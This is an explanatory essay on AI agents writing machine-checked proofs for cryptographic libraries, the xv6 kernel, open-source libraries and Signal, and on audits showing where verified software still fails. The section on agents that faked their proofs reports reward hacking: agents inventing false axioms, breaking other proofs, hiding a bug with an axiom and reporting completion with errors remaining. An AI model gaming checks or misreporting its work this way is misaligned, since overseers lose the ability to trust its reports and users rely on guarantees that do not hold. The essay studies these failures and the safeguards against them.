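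Finding the invariant takes most of the thought, and a machine can often complete the remaining steps. In a large program, every function gets its own precondition and postcondition, together called its contract. The proof of a function relies only on the contracts of the functions it calls, not on their code. This keeps the work manageable, but changing one contract can break proofs throughout the program.

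### What proofs cost by hand

The standard example of a large proof is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that, as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Each line of code therefore required 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work. If a person-year cost $200,000, the proof cost about $460 per line of code. Building the kernel took only about two person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

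The other landmark is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, so a faulty one can break a correct program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates CompCert to 2005 and describes it as one of the first major successes in verifying large software.

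Leroy's team divided the translation into many small steps, each from one intermediate language to the next, and defined precisely what programs in each language mean. They proved that the translated program at each step does only what the original allows. Together, these proofs cover the whole translation from C to the processor's instructions, provided that the original program has no undefined behaviour. For a few complicated steps, such as assigning variables to the processor's registers, the team proved a checker that examines the translator's result each time, instead of proving the translator itself.

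Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the effort as six years for CompCert and twenty years for seL4, but the seL4 figure is in person-years, and the CompCert figure probably is too.

Kleppmann argued that at such prices most developers were right not to write proofs, because bugs cost them less than proofs would, in part because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He also guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write these proofs. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would make verification vastly cheaper and bring it into ordinary software engineering. He reasoned that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

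### A few dollars a line

Cryptographic code was an obvious place to start because it is short, faults in it are dangerous, and official standards describe exactly what it should compute. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) worked on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They proved that 16,700 lines of Rust code, some in use and some experimental, match the standards and never stop with an error when callers meet the preconditions.

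The tool Aeneas translated the Rust code into Lean. Separately, the team and its AI agents translated the standards into Lean, line by line where possible, so that reviewers could compare the two side by side. The agents then wrote proofs that the code meets the standards, and Lean's kernel checked them.

A function simplified from the encryption standard ML-KEM shows what such a proof involves. It computes the remainder when x is divided by 3,329 without using division, which is slow. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, which is 2^32 / 3,329 rounded up, and then drops the last 32 bits to get the quotient. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1, so the remainder is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. The precondition is that x is less than 6,658, and the postcondition is that the result equals the true remainder. Given two lines of instructions, Lean's automation proves the postcondition, and also that no multiplication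 overflows and that the subtraction never goes below zero. Every function that calls this one then needs a proof that it passes a number below 6,658.

Ho and colleagues estimated that a proof from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average, though the cost varies widely by algorithm and AI model. At three dollars a line, all 16,700 lines would cost about $50,000. This covers the AI's work but not the salaries of the people who built the tools and reviewed the specifications.

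Early in the project, the team spent about six months verifying one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm, and people needed a few days to review it. Both the tools and the AI had improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each. A comparison on seven hard proofs better isolates the effect of improved AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed each proof in a single session, about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times more cheaply than Claude Opus 4.8.

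The proofs also exposed bugs, including one in FrodoKEM, another encryption algorithm. The bug was in a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. The function builds a number with a 1 in each bit position where any pair of corresponding entries differs. It then subtracts 1, drops the last 8 bits and returns the last 8 of those that remain. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, the number is 7, and the function correctly returns 0. But if each of the 16 bit positions differs in at least one pair, the number is 65,535, and the function returns 255, the result for equal lists.

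Two long random lists almost always differ in all 16 positions, so the function fails on ordinary inputs. A tester who tried only small numbers would have missed the mistake. The program should have dropped 16 bits. Ho and colleagues warned that the mistake could make the program return a value that depends on a secret when it should have rejected the message.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reported even lower costs. Their system, CryptoProver, took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in AI fees to write all the internal contracts and proofs for curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal. The library's original developers had reported a focused five-month effort by three people.

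Sun and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison favors the AI. People had already supplied the contracts for the public functions, a library of trusted mathematical facts, and the order of the proofs. The five months are also calendar time, which may include other work. For a second library, people wrote a formal version of the published standard for the ChaCha20 cipher, and CryptoProver produced the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14.

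Neither team tried to prove that an attacker can't learn a secret key by timing the code. Microsoft's engineers wrote SymCrypt to resist such attacks, and they test the compiled program for leaks, but the Lean proofs do not cover timing. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, February 2026) had used this kind of leak as an example of what a proof can catch and testing can miss. A proof can catch such a leak only if both the specification and the model of the machine include timing.

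### Agents that faked their proofs

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, also wrote in that essay that a proof "cannot be gamed". He argued that an AI system can pass a fixed set of tests by memorising the answers, but a proof has to cover every input. He was right when the statement and axioms are fixed, but an agent that can edit the statement or add axioms can easily cheat.

Sun and colleagues took a copy of curve25519-dalek with a finished proof, removed the proofs at 1,178 places and told an early version of the CryptoProver agent to fill the gaps. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of what the checker required. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. One of these axioms stated, with no precondition, that any bytes are the compressed form of any point on the curve. In five other places,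 the agent had completed one proof by breaking another part of the library.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to measure. The agent didn't need to cheat, since the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements in a fresh session for $45. Sun and colleagues traced the inventions to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing notes.

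The agent's instructions prohibited adding axioms and damaging other modules, but it did both. A third rule, against changing the specification, held through all 451 rounds because a program enforced it. The team therefore replaced its instructions with eight automatic checks. One rejects any new axiom, and another rejects any round in which the agent looks up the old proof in the project's history.

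Claude Fable 5, the model used in the successful 11.4-hour run, did worse on the same task without these checks and the rest of CryptoProver. The run cost $1,117, and after 7.4 hours the model reported that it had finished, but running the proof checker on the whole library revealed seven remaining errors.

Ho and colleagues also saw models try to cheat by using unsound assumptions or weaker goals. Their agents could not change specifications or axioms while writing proofs unless a person approved the change. Such restrictions take little effort compared with reading the proofs, but they block only tricks that somebody anticipated.

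### An operating system in 102 days

Cryptographic functions mostly turn one set of numbers into another. An operating system is much harder to verify because many things happen at once: several processors share memory, devices interrupt them, and the power may fail while the system is writing a file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved the correctness of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at MIT that was not designed with proofs in mind. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly.

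The two researchers verified the compiled program, so a compiler bug could not undermine the result. Their main theorem describes what a user can see on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, for instance, the only output the system can produce is `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. Even this guarantee holds only if most of the kernel works, because a fault in memory, scheduling or the file system could corrupt the output.

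The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* attributes 1,266,274 of these lines to AI agents and the remaining 331,166 to other tools, so people wrote none of the Rocq directly. The agents wrote about 190 lines for each line of the xv6 kernel. seL4 has 23 lines of proof per line of kernel, but the xv6 proof also covers the hardware in much finer detail.

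Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the method and were heavily involved in choosing the intermediate contracts. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents good at proving a well-chosen statement but poor at choosing one. For the file system, the agents wrote contracts about individual bytes on the disk, which grew too long to handle. The researchers had the agents introduce the ideas of a file and a directory, and the agents could then finish the proofs.

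When the researchers did not fully understand a problem, the agents sometimes worked for days, adding more and more statements without getting closer to a proof. The researchers solved this by discarding the work and starting again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the kernel took three attempts each. On one function, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug the agent had not noticed.

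Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving power failures was empty, because the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They then proved the intended theorem.

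The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and two in the hardware model and its tools. One resembled the midpoint fault. The kernel counted the links to each file without checking for overflow, so enough links made the count negative, and deleting one then crashed the system. Another was in the startup code. Developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware. By default, QEMU starts in a different mode from the one in the official specification, so more tests on it would not have found the bug. On a machine that followed the specification, the kernel would have received a kind of interruption it could not handle.

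The theorem limits what the system can output but does not guarantee that it outputs anything. A computer that froze after starting up would satisfy the theorem, though the researchers ran xv6 and saw that it does respond. They also did not prove that one program cannot obtain another's secret data.

The agents made it much easier to keep the proof up to date. Even a small change to xv6 can move instructions throughout the compiled program and break proofs everywhere. Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought human engineers would be unlikely to repair them all after every change, but an agent did it within several hours each time. Hand-written proofs were a poor fit for software that changes every week, and this result suggests that AI can make frequent changes much less of a problem.

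### From a fuzz test to a checked proof

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Writing a specification for each library would have taken people a long time, so the project, called OSS-Verify, used the fuzzing harnesses that developers had already written. A harness is a small program that passes random bytes to some of a library's functions. Lim and colleagues describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 harnesses into specifications.

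It starts by compiling the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor whose instructions have a published formal definition. The compiler adds checks that turn hidden errors, such as reading past the end of a list, into crashes, so showing that the program never crashes also shows that it never makes those errors.

A tool then combines the compiled program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem entirely automatically. The theorem states that the program finishes normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whatever the operating system does within the model. Some harnesses also check that decompressing compressed data restores the original, so their theorems cover that property too.

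Claude then tries to write a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's small kernel checks the result. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, the tool generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude starts proving that theorem. The easiest way to prove that a program never crashes is to remove its functionality, so the scoring penalises repairs and rewards Claude for proving which inputs a repair affects. The system also logs every repair for an audit.

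A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and people need to read almost none of them. But they do need to trust the harness, the theorem statement, the models of the processor and Linux, the proof checker, and the computer that runs the checker.

Reports disagree about the total size of the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives 180 million lines, while others give a billion. The lower figure is very probably right. At 600,000 lines each, the 239 proofs would total 143 million lines, and a few unusually long ones could account for the other 37 million. A total of a billion lines would require an average of more than four million per proof.

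The project found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine lists several that had escaped years of ordinary testing, including one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers rarely try such inputs because they are slow to process. Similarly, nobody tested Bentley's binary search on a billion-element list.

But the proofs cover only what each harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading a stream of data. Each call should copy at most the bytes remaining in the stream, but a bug makes the library check the request against the stream's total length instead. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. On a first read, the remaining bytes and the total are the same, so the proof succeeds. A program that requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream is using the library as intended,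 but the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

The theorem also applies to a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on other processors, compiled without the extra checks. They still benefit from the faults that Claude found and repaired in the source code, but the guarantee does not strictly extend to their compiled versions. Anthropic stressed that the verified libraries are not free of all errors.

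### Secrecy in Signal

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the core cryptographic code of Signal, whose protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. The property proved is more ambitious than the absence of crashes, since software can leak every message it handles without crashing. In ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the DeepMind researchers Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri called it the first time anyone had formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol, with or without AI.

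Signal changes its keys constantly, so that someone who steals today's key cannot work out yesterday's and read old messages. If the thief loses access to the device, later key changes can also stop them from reading new messages. The DeepMind team proved such properties, along with secrecy and authentication, for the code that sets up a conversation and the code that changes its keys. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that these guarantees do not help a user whose phone an attacker still controls.

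Human experts and AI models wrote the security goals in Lean, and the experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then proved these goals in two parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the protocol and its specification, according to Tom's Hardware. Another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the individual instructions in the compiled code. The second part is larger because a short step in the protocol, such as deriving a new key, becomes many operations on registers and memory. The project took four weeks.

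These 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, which state the security goals and describe how the machine works. Those lines are 0.4% of the total but about three times as long as the seL4 kernel. The agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of the code for people to check again.

To test whether the specification could distinguish good code from bad, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is good evidence that the security goals are not trivial, because the faulty versions would have met trivial goals too. But testing with two known bugs cannot show whether the specification covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

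The proof does not cover the whole Signal app, and it assumes that the low-level cryptographic components meet their contracts. One of Signal's components is curve25519-dalek, the library that CryptoProver verified, so the two results might be combined. Somebody would first have to show that the contracts match, because Sun and colleagues worked on Rust source code with a different proof tool.

### Where the specifications came from

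Kleppmann forecast that proofs would become cheaper, and within a year they did, at least for projects like these. He also forecast that verification would become mainstream, which has not yet been tested. Specialists at Microsoft, MIT, Stanford, Anthropic and Google led this work and chose programs that suited it. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that both of their libraries were favourable choices.

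He also expected the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to deciding what to prove, and Lim and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that it had. SymCrypt's core specifications are much shorter than its proofs, with about 2,800 lines against the 125,000 lines of proof the agents wrote. But those specifications are based on standards with more than 25,000 lines of text, which cryptographers had already spent years agreeing on. Few companies have comparable standards for a payroll system or a hospital's booking software.

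As a shortcut, de Moura proposed using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one, and having the AI prove that the two always give the same result. Testers already check fast programs against slow ones, but a proof covers every input. The shortcut works for sorting and compression, but it is hard to imagine a simple version of a web browser that could serve as a specification.

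His main example was zlib, a widely used compression library. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite it in Lean with minimal guidance and prove that decompressing compressed data restores the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte. The statement is only a few lines long and easy to understand, but a program that never shrank the data could satisfy it. Someone else later fuzzed a verified zlib and found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, as *who watches the watchers* describes.

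AI can help to write specifications too. Lim and colleagues had agents read the code and documentation of 29 libraries and write a new kind of harness for each, in which the input bytes determine which functions to call, in what order and with what values. One proof would then cover every legitimate use of the library. The harness must also exclude illegitimate uses, such as reading from a closed stream, because otherwise users' mistakes would be counted as bugs in the library. The agents had to infer which uses are legitimate, and the researchers checked the harnesses by hand.

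The 29 harnesses are harder to prove than an ordinary fuzz harness because the proof must cover call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues published them as a challenge for other teams' AI provers.

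## Audits of software that had been proved correct

Verified programs can still fail, and one way to learn how often is to look for faults in them. Since at least 2011, researchers have tested verified software the same way they would test unverified software. They have also read the theorems to check exactly what was proved.

### CompCert (2011)

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested eleven C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, wrote random C programs, each of which printed a number summarising its calculations. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. The hard part was avoiding the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, because compilers may legitimately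 disagree about those.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert mistranslated this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1. Since −1 is less than both, the function should return 1, but CompCert's translation returned 0. The translation apparently compared the numbers as unsigned integers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This fault and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not cover.

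Another fault was in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The model left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the next program in the chain to reject such instructions. It did, so nobody ended up with a faulty program.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the optimisations happen, after about six years of processor time. They found bugs in that part of all the other compilers they tested. This clean result is stronger evidence than clean test results often are, because the same tests had found hundreds of bugs in CompCert's competitors. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

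### Three distributed systems (2017)

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even if servers crash or messages go missing. The rules for keeping them consistent, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

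Eleven of the bugs were in or around the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because it treated each read from the network as a whole request. Another of the eleven was a crash in code generated from the verified part, whose proof did not cover memory use. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of memory while listing the missed requests.

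Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require that each request take effect only once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that executes both copies of "add 1" ends up with the wrong total. IronFleet's server did discard duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a sample program was meant to check that anyone who can see a post can also see the photo uploaded before it. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty after establishing that the post read "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

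The other three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's output only as far as the line that counts errors. If the prover crashed, the notice came after that line, so the build program missed it and approved any code. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. Those systems were larger and had many more users to report problems, so the totals are not comparable. Still, eight months of searching specifically for protocol bugs turned up none in the verified systems, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

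### A fault beneath the proof (2026)

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an audit of lean-zip, the compression library that AI had rewritten and verified in Lean. Claude did most of the auditing. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it had known the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and their 105.8 million runs exposed no memory faults in the verified code.

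They did expose one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, which is the same kind of error as the midpoint overflow. The program then reads its data into a space far too small for it. A 156-byte archive that gives a false size for its contents can trigger the fault. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had it.

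The fuzzers also found that lean-zip ran out of memory and crashed on an archive whose header gave its size as several exabytes. This was an ordinary bug in the code that reads archive headers, about which nothing had been proved. The runtime fault is more worrying because it affects other Lean programs too, however carefully their developers verified them.

### SP1 Hypercube (2026)

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so others can check the result without rerunning the program. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and Nethermind, another company, had used Lean to verify how SP1 handles 62 RISC-V instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) compared the announcement with the Lean files.

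A standard set of RISC-V tests had exposed a bug in how SP1 handled JALR, an instruction that jumps to another place in the program. The processor should add an offset to an address and then set the last bit of the sum to 0, so 1,001 becomes 1,000. SP1 left out the last step and required the sum to be a multiple of 4, so it crashed when the sum was 1,001.

The Lean theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it was true but did not cover the inputs that caused the crash. Compilers rarely produce such jumps. The bug could stop SP1 from producing a proof but not make it certify a false result. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

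Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether the assumptions were reasonable. The agent found that the theorem about an instruction called SLTI assumed that one number was both 0 and 1. Lean accepted the theorem because anything follows from a contradiction, but the theorem applied to no case. Somebody had copied an assumption from a neighbouring instruction. The agent also found that the specifications for loading two or four bytes from memory described loading one byte.

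Some other proofs were unfinished or missing. Gunton counted complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. SP1 had always handled SLTI correctly, and the theorem was easy to prove once the stray assumption was removed. Finding that assumption required reading the theorem's statement but not its proof.

### Proofs that nobody ran

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen wrote that nobody had found bugs in the verified code of libcrux, the company's cryptographic library, and invited people to report any they found. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported three bugs.

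One error was in libcrux's specification of the encryption standard ML-KEM, which compresses numbers into a few bits and later expands them. Expanding 0 should give 0, but for one-bit numbers the specification gave 832, because it used the compression function's rounding constant in both functions. The program was correct, so trying to prove that it met the specification should have exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the checker accept the proof without checking it. For the same reason, nobody noticed a false lemma stating that every 12-bit number fits in one bit. Cryspen's documentation listed both pieces of code as verified.

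The two companies were quarrelling openly, and Symbolic Software's post is hostile in tone, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. The post's three examples are evidence against Cryspen's procedures more than against proofs, because running the proofs would probably have exposed all three. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a later paper from Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

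Bhargavan also described the record of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines.

### Verified to return a non-negative number

Experts chose the specifications for all these systems, though they sometimes made mistakes. "Verified" can mean much less when AI writes the specification along with the program and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

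They reproduced a published method in which an AI model solves a programming exercise in Dafny and a compiler translates the result into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each exercise ten times. The last two columns below give percentages of the accepted programs:

| Set of exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Had any postcondition | Had a postcondition tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
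| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, about 95% of the "verified" programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that they were well formed and would finish, but not that they returned the right answer. This was largely because Claude copied the example in the method's prompt, which had no postcondition, only sample inputs with expected outputs. Dafny assumes during verification that the program produces those outputs, and tests this only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blamed the use of the acceptance rate as a measure rather than the method, which its inventors had never designed to prove general correctness.

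A program with a postcondition can be just as wrong. One of their examples is a program that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny it could look like this, with the postcondition after the word `ensures`:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
    result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
    result := 0;
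}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, this program returns 0. Dafny accepts it because `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is not negative. A proper specification would require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, the program could return a billion, and without the second, it could return 3.

Vempaty and colleagues counted a postcondition toward the 1.9% only if it mentioned by name something defined in the specification, so the other 98.1% of proofs were not necessarily empty. A program that doubles a number can have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is complete and useful but would fail this check, whereas `MaxCorrect` passes it. The share of programs with no postcondition is therefore the more informative figure.

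They also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. On two sets of exercises in Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves could also have caused failures, and the totals do not separate these causes.

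On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and also passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) passed a stricter series of checks. One check turns the postcondition into a program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Many of the programs that failed were probably correct, but their specifications would have allowed incorrect programs too.

All these results come from one model, and newer models are better. A prompt that asked for postconditions would very likely have produced more of them, but asking may not be enough. In the Python experiments, programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval, though this could be because Claude tended to write postconditions for harder exercises.

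### Are specifications harder to check than programs?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that a claim of verification is harder to check than a claim that a program has a bug. One can check a bug report by running the program on the reported input, whereas a proof makes a claim about every input. A computer can check the proof itself, but a mistake anywhere in its trusted base can undermine the whole claim.

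People used to rely partly on reputation when judging verified software. The researchers who built CompCert and seL4 spent years on them, other experts reviewed the work, and nobody suspected them of proving something trivial. Keles roughly estimates that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which is far too much for the same few experts to review. Keles is optimistic about verification, but wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software verified. Some software may have no exact standard of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat, and no formula exists for the seat.

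*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives examples of AI systems getting the specification or the formal model wrong. One system had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable, just as in the SLTI theorem. In another case, Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store. It essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of a well-known paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that customers need help, but both examples are specific enough to check.

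The main reply is that a specification is usually much shorter and simpler than the program, so it is easier to read. Pant (2026) points out in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that lean-zip's main requirement fits on one line, while its proof takes 32,000 lines. For Microsoft's SymCrypt, the core specifications are about a sixth as long as the code. Fonseca and colleagues found that the parts responsible for the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. An auditor who knows where to look can therefore skip most of the system.

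The proved properties have also held up well. Six years of processor time on CompCert, eight months of work on the distributed systems and 105.8 million runs of lean-zip exposed no violation of a correctly stated and proved property. Keles does not deny this, and the two positions are compatible. Proofs remove most of what people would otherwise have to check, but the rest needs more care than it often gets.

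Fonseca and colleagues explained why even an imperfect specification helps. A fault gets through only if the program is wrong and the specification or the verifier is also wrong in a way that hides it. In libcrux, the specification was wrong but the program was right, so there was no fault for it to hide. The same was true of SLTI.

This protection is weaker if the same AI writes both the program and the specification, because it can misread the requirements the same way twice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such a case in an AI-written version of FrodoKEM. The program packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. The specification had the same error, so every proof succeeded. Tests with published inputs and outputs for the larger versions revealed the error immediately.

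### Testing the specification

Much of this checking can be automated. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may be missing something, though a person has to decide whether the disabled feature mattered. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts on one of IronFleet's functions, 377 on another and 8,015 on a third to rediscover the missing rule about duplicates.

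Tests can also compare a formal model with the real program. Cedar, a language for access rules, has a specification in Lean and a working version in Rust. According to Pant, its developers run about 100 million random inputs through both every night and release nothing until the two agree. This would catch a model that, like Etcd's, had little to do with the code, but not a mistake present in both.

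AI agents can look for contradictions in specifications. For the benchmark *Vero* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 cases of specifications that were false, impossible to meet or in conflict with one another, and OpenAI's Codex found 30. Both agents found 25 of the same cases, so together they found 38. If they had searched independently, this overlap would suggest a total of about 40, with only one or two missed. But they probably tend to overlook the same cases, which would make the true total higher. This kind of audit also cannot detect a specification that is consistent and achievable but describes the wrong program. Somebody has to compare the specification with what the users want, or at least with a published standard. But the reviewers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) found defects in published standards as well as in the specifications that AI agents had written from them.

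## Controlled experiments: how well people and AI find faults

A second check is most useful when it catches faults that the first one missed. In 1978 computer scientists proposed N-version programming, a way to get this benefit while a program runs. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, and all the versions run at once and vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, two out of three will almost never be wrong at the same time. The method appealed to designers of safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs disagreed.

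### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), doubted that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, since people often make the same mistakes even when they work alone. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar readings to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program had to check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. The students could consult any books but could not consult each other.

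Knight and Leveson required each program to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They estimated that a real radar would take about 20 years to produce a million such unusual events.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

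Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of small angles are so close to 1 that they come out equal when precision is limited.

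Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared mistakes, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. A shared education doesn't explain them either, since students at both universities made them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made them too.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the 200 tests inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. About five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

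They also found no sign that the critics had tested their own programs for independence. The critics had counted identical faults and found few. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a majority vote fails whenever most of the versions do so.

A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, then ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs from four universities. The programmers had followed a process much like the one the critics recommended, but the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This contradicted the critics' main explanation, that careless programming had produced the earlier result. However, each experiment used a single specification, so neither can show how strongly failures are linked in other software.

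### What shared mistakes do to a vote

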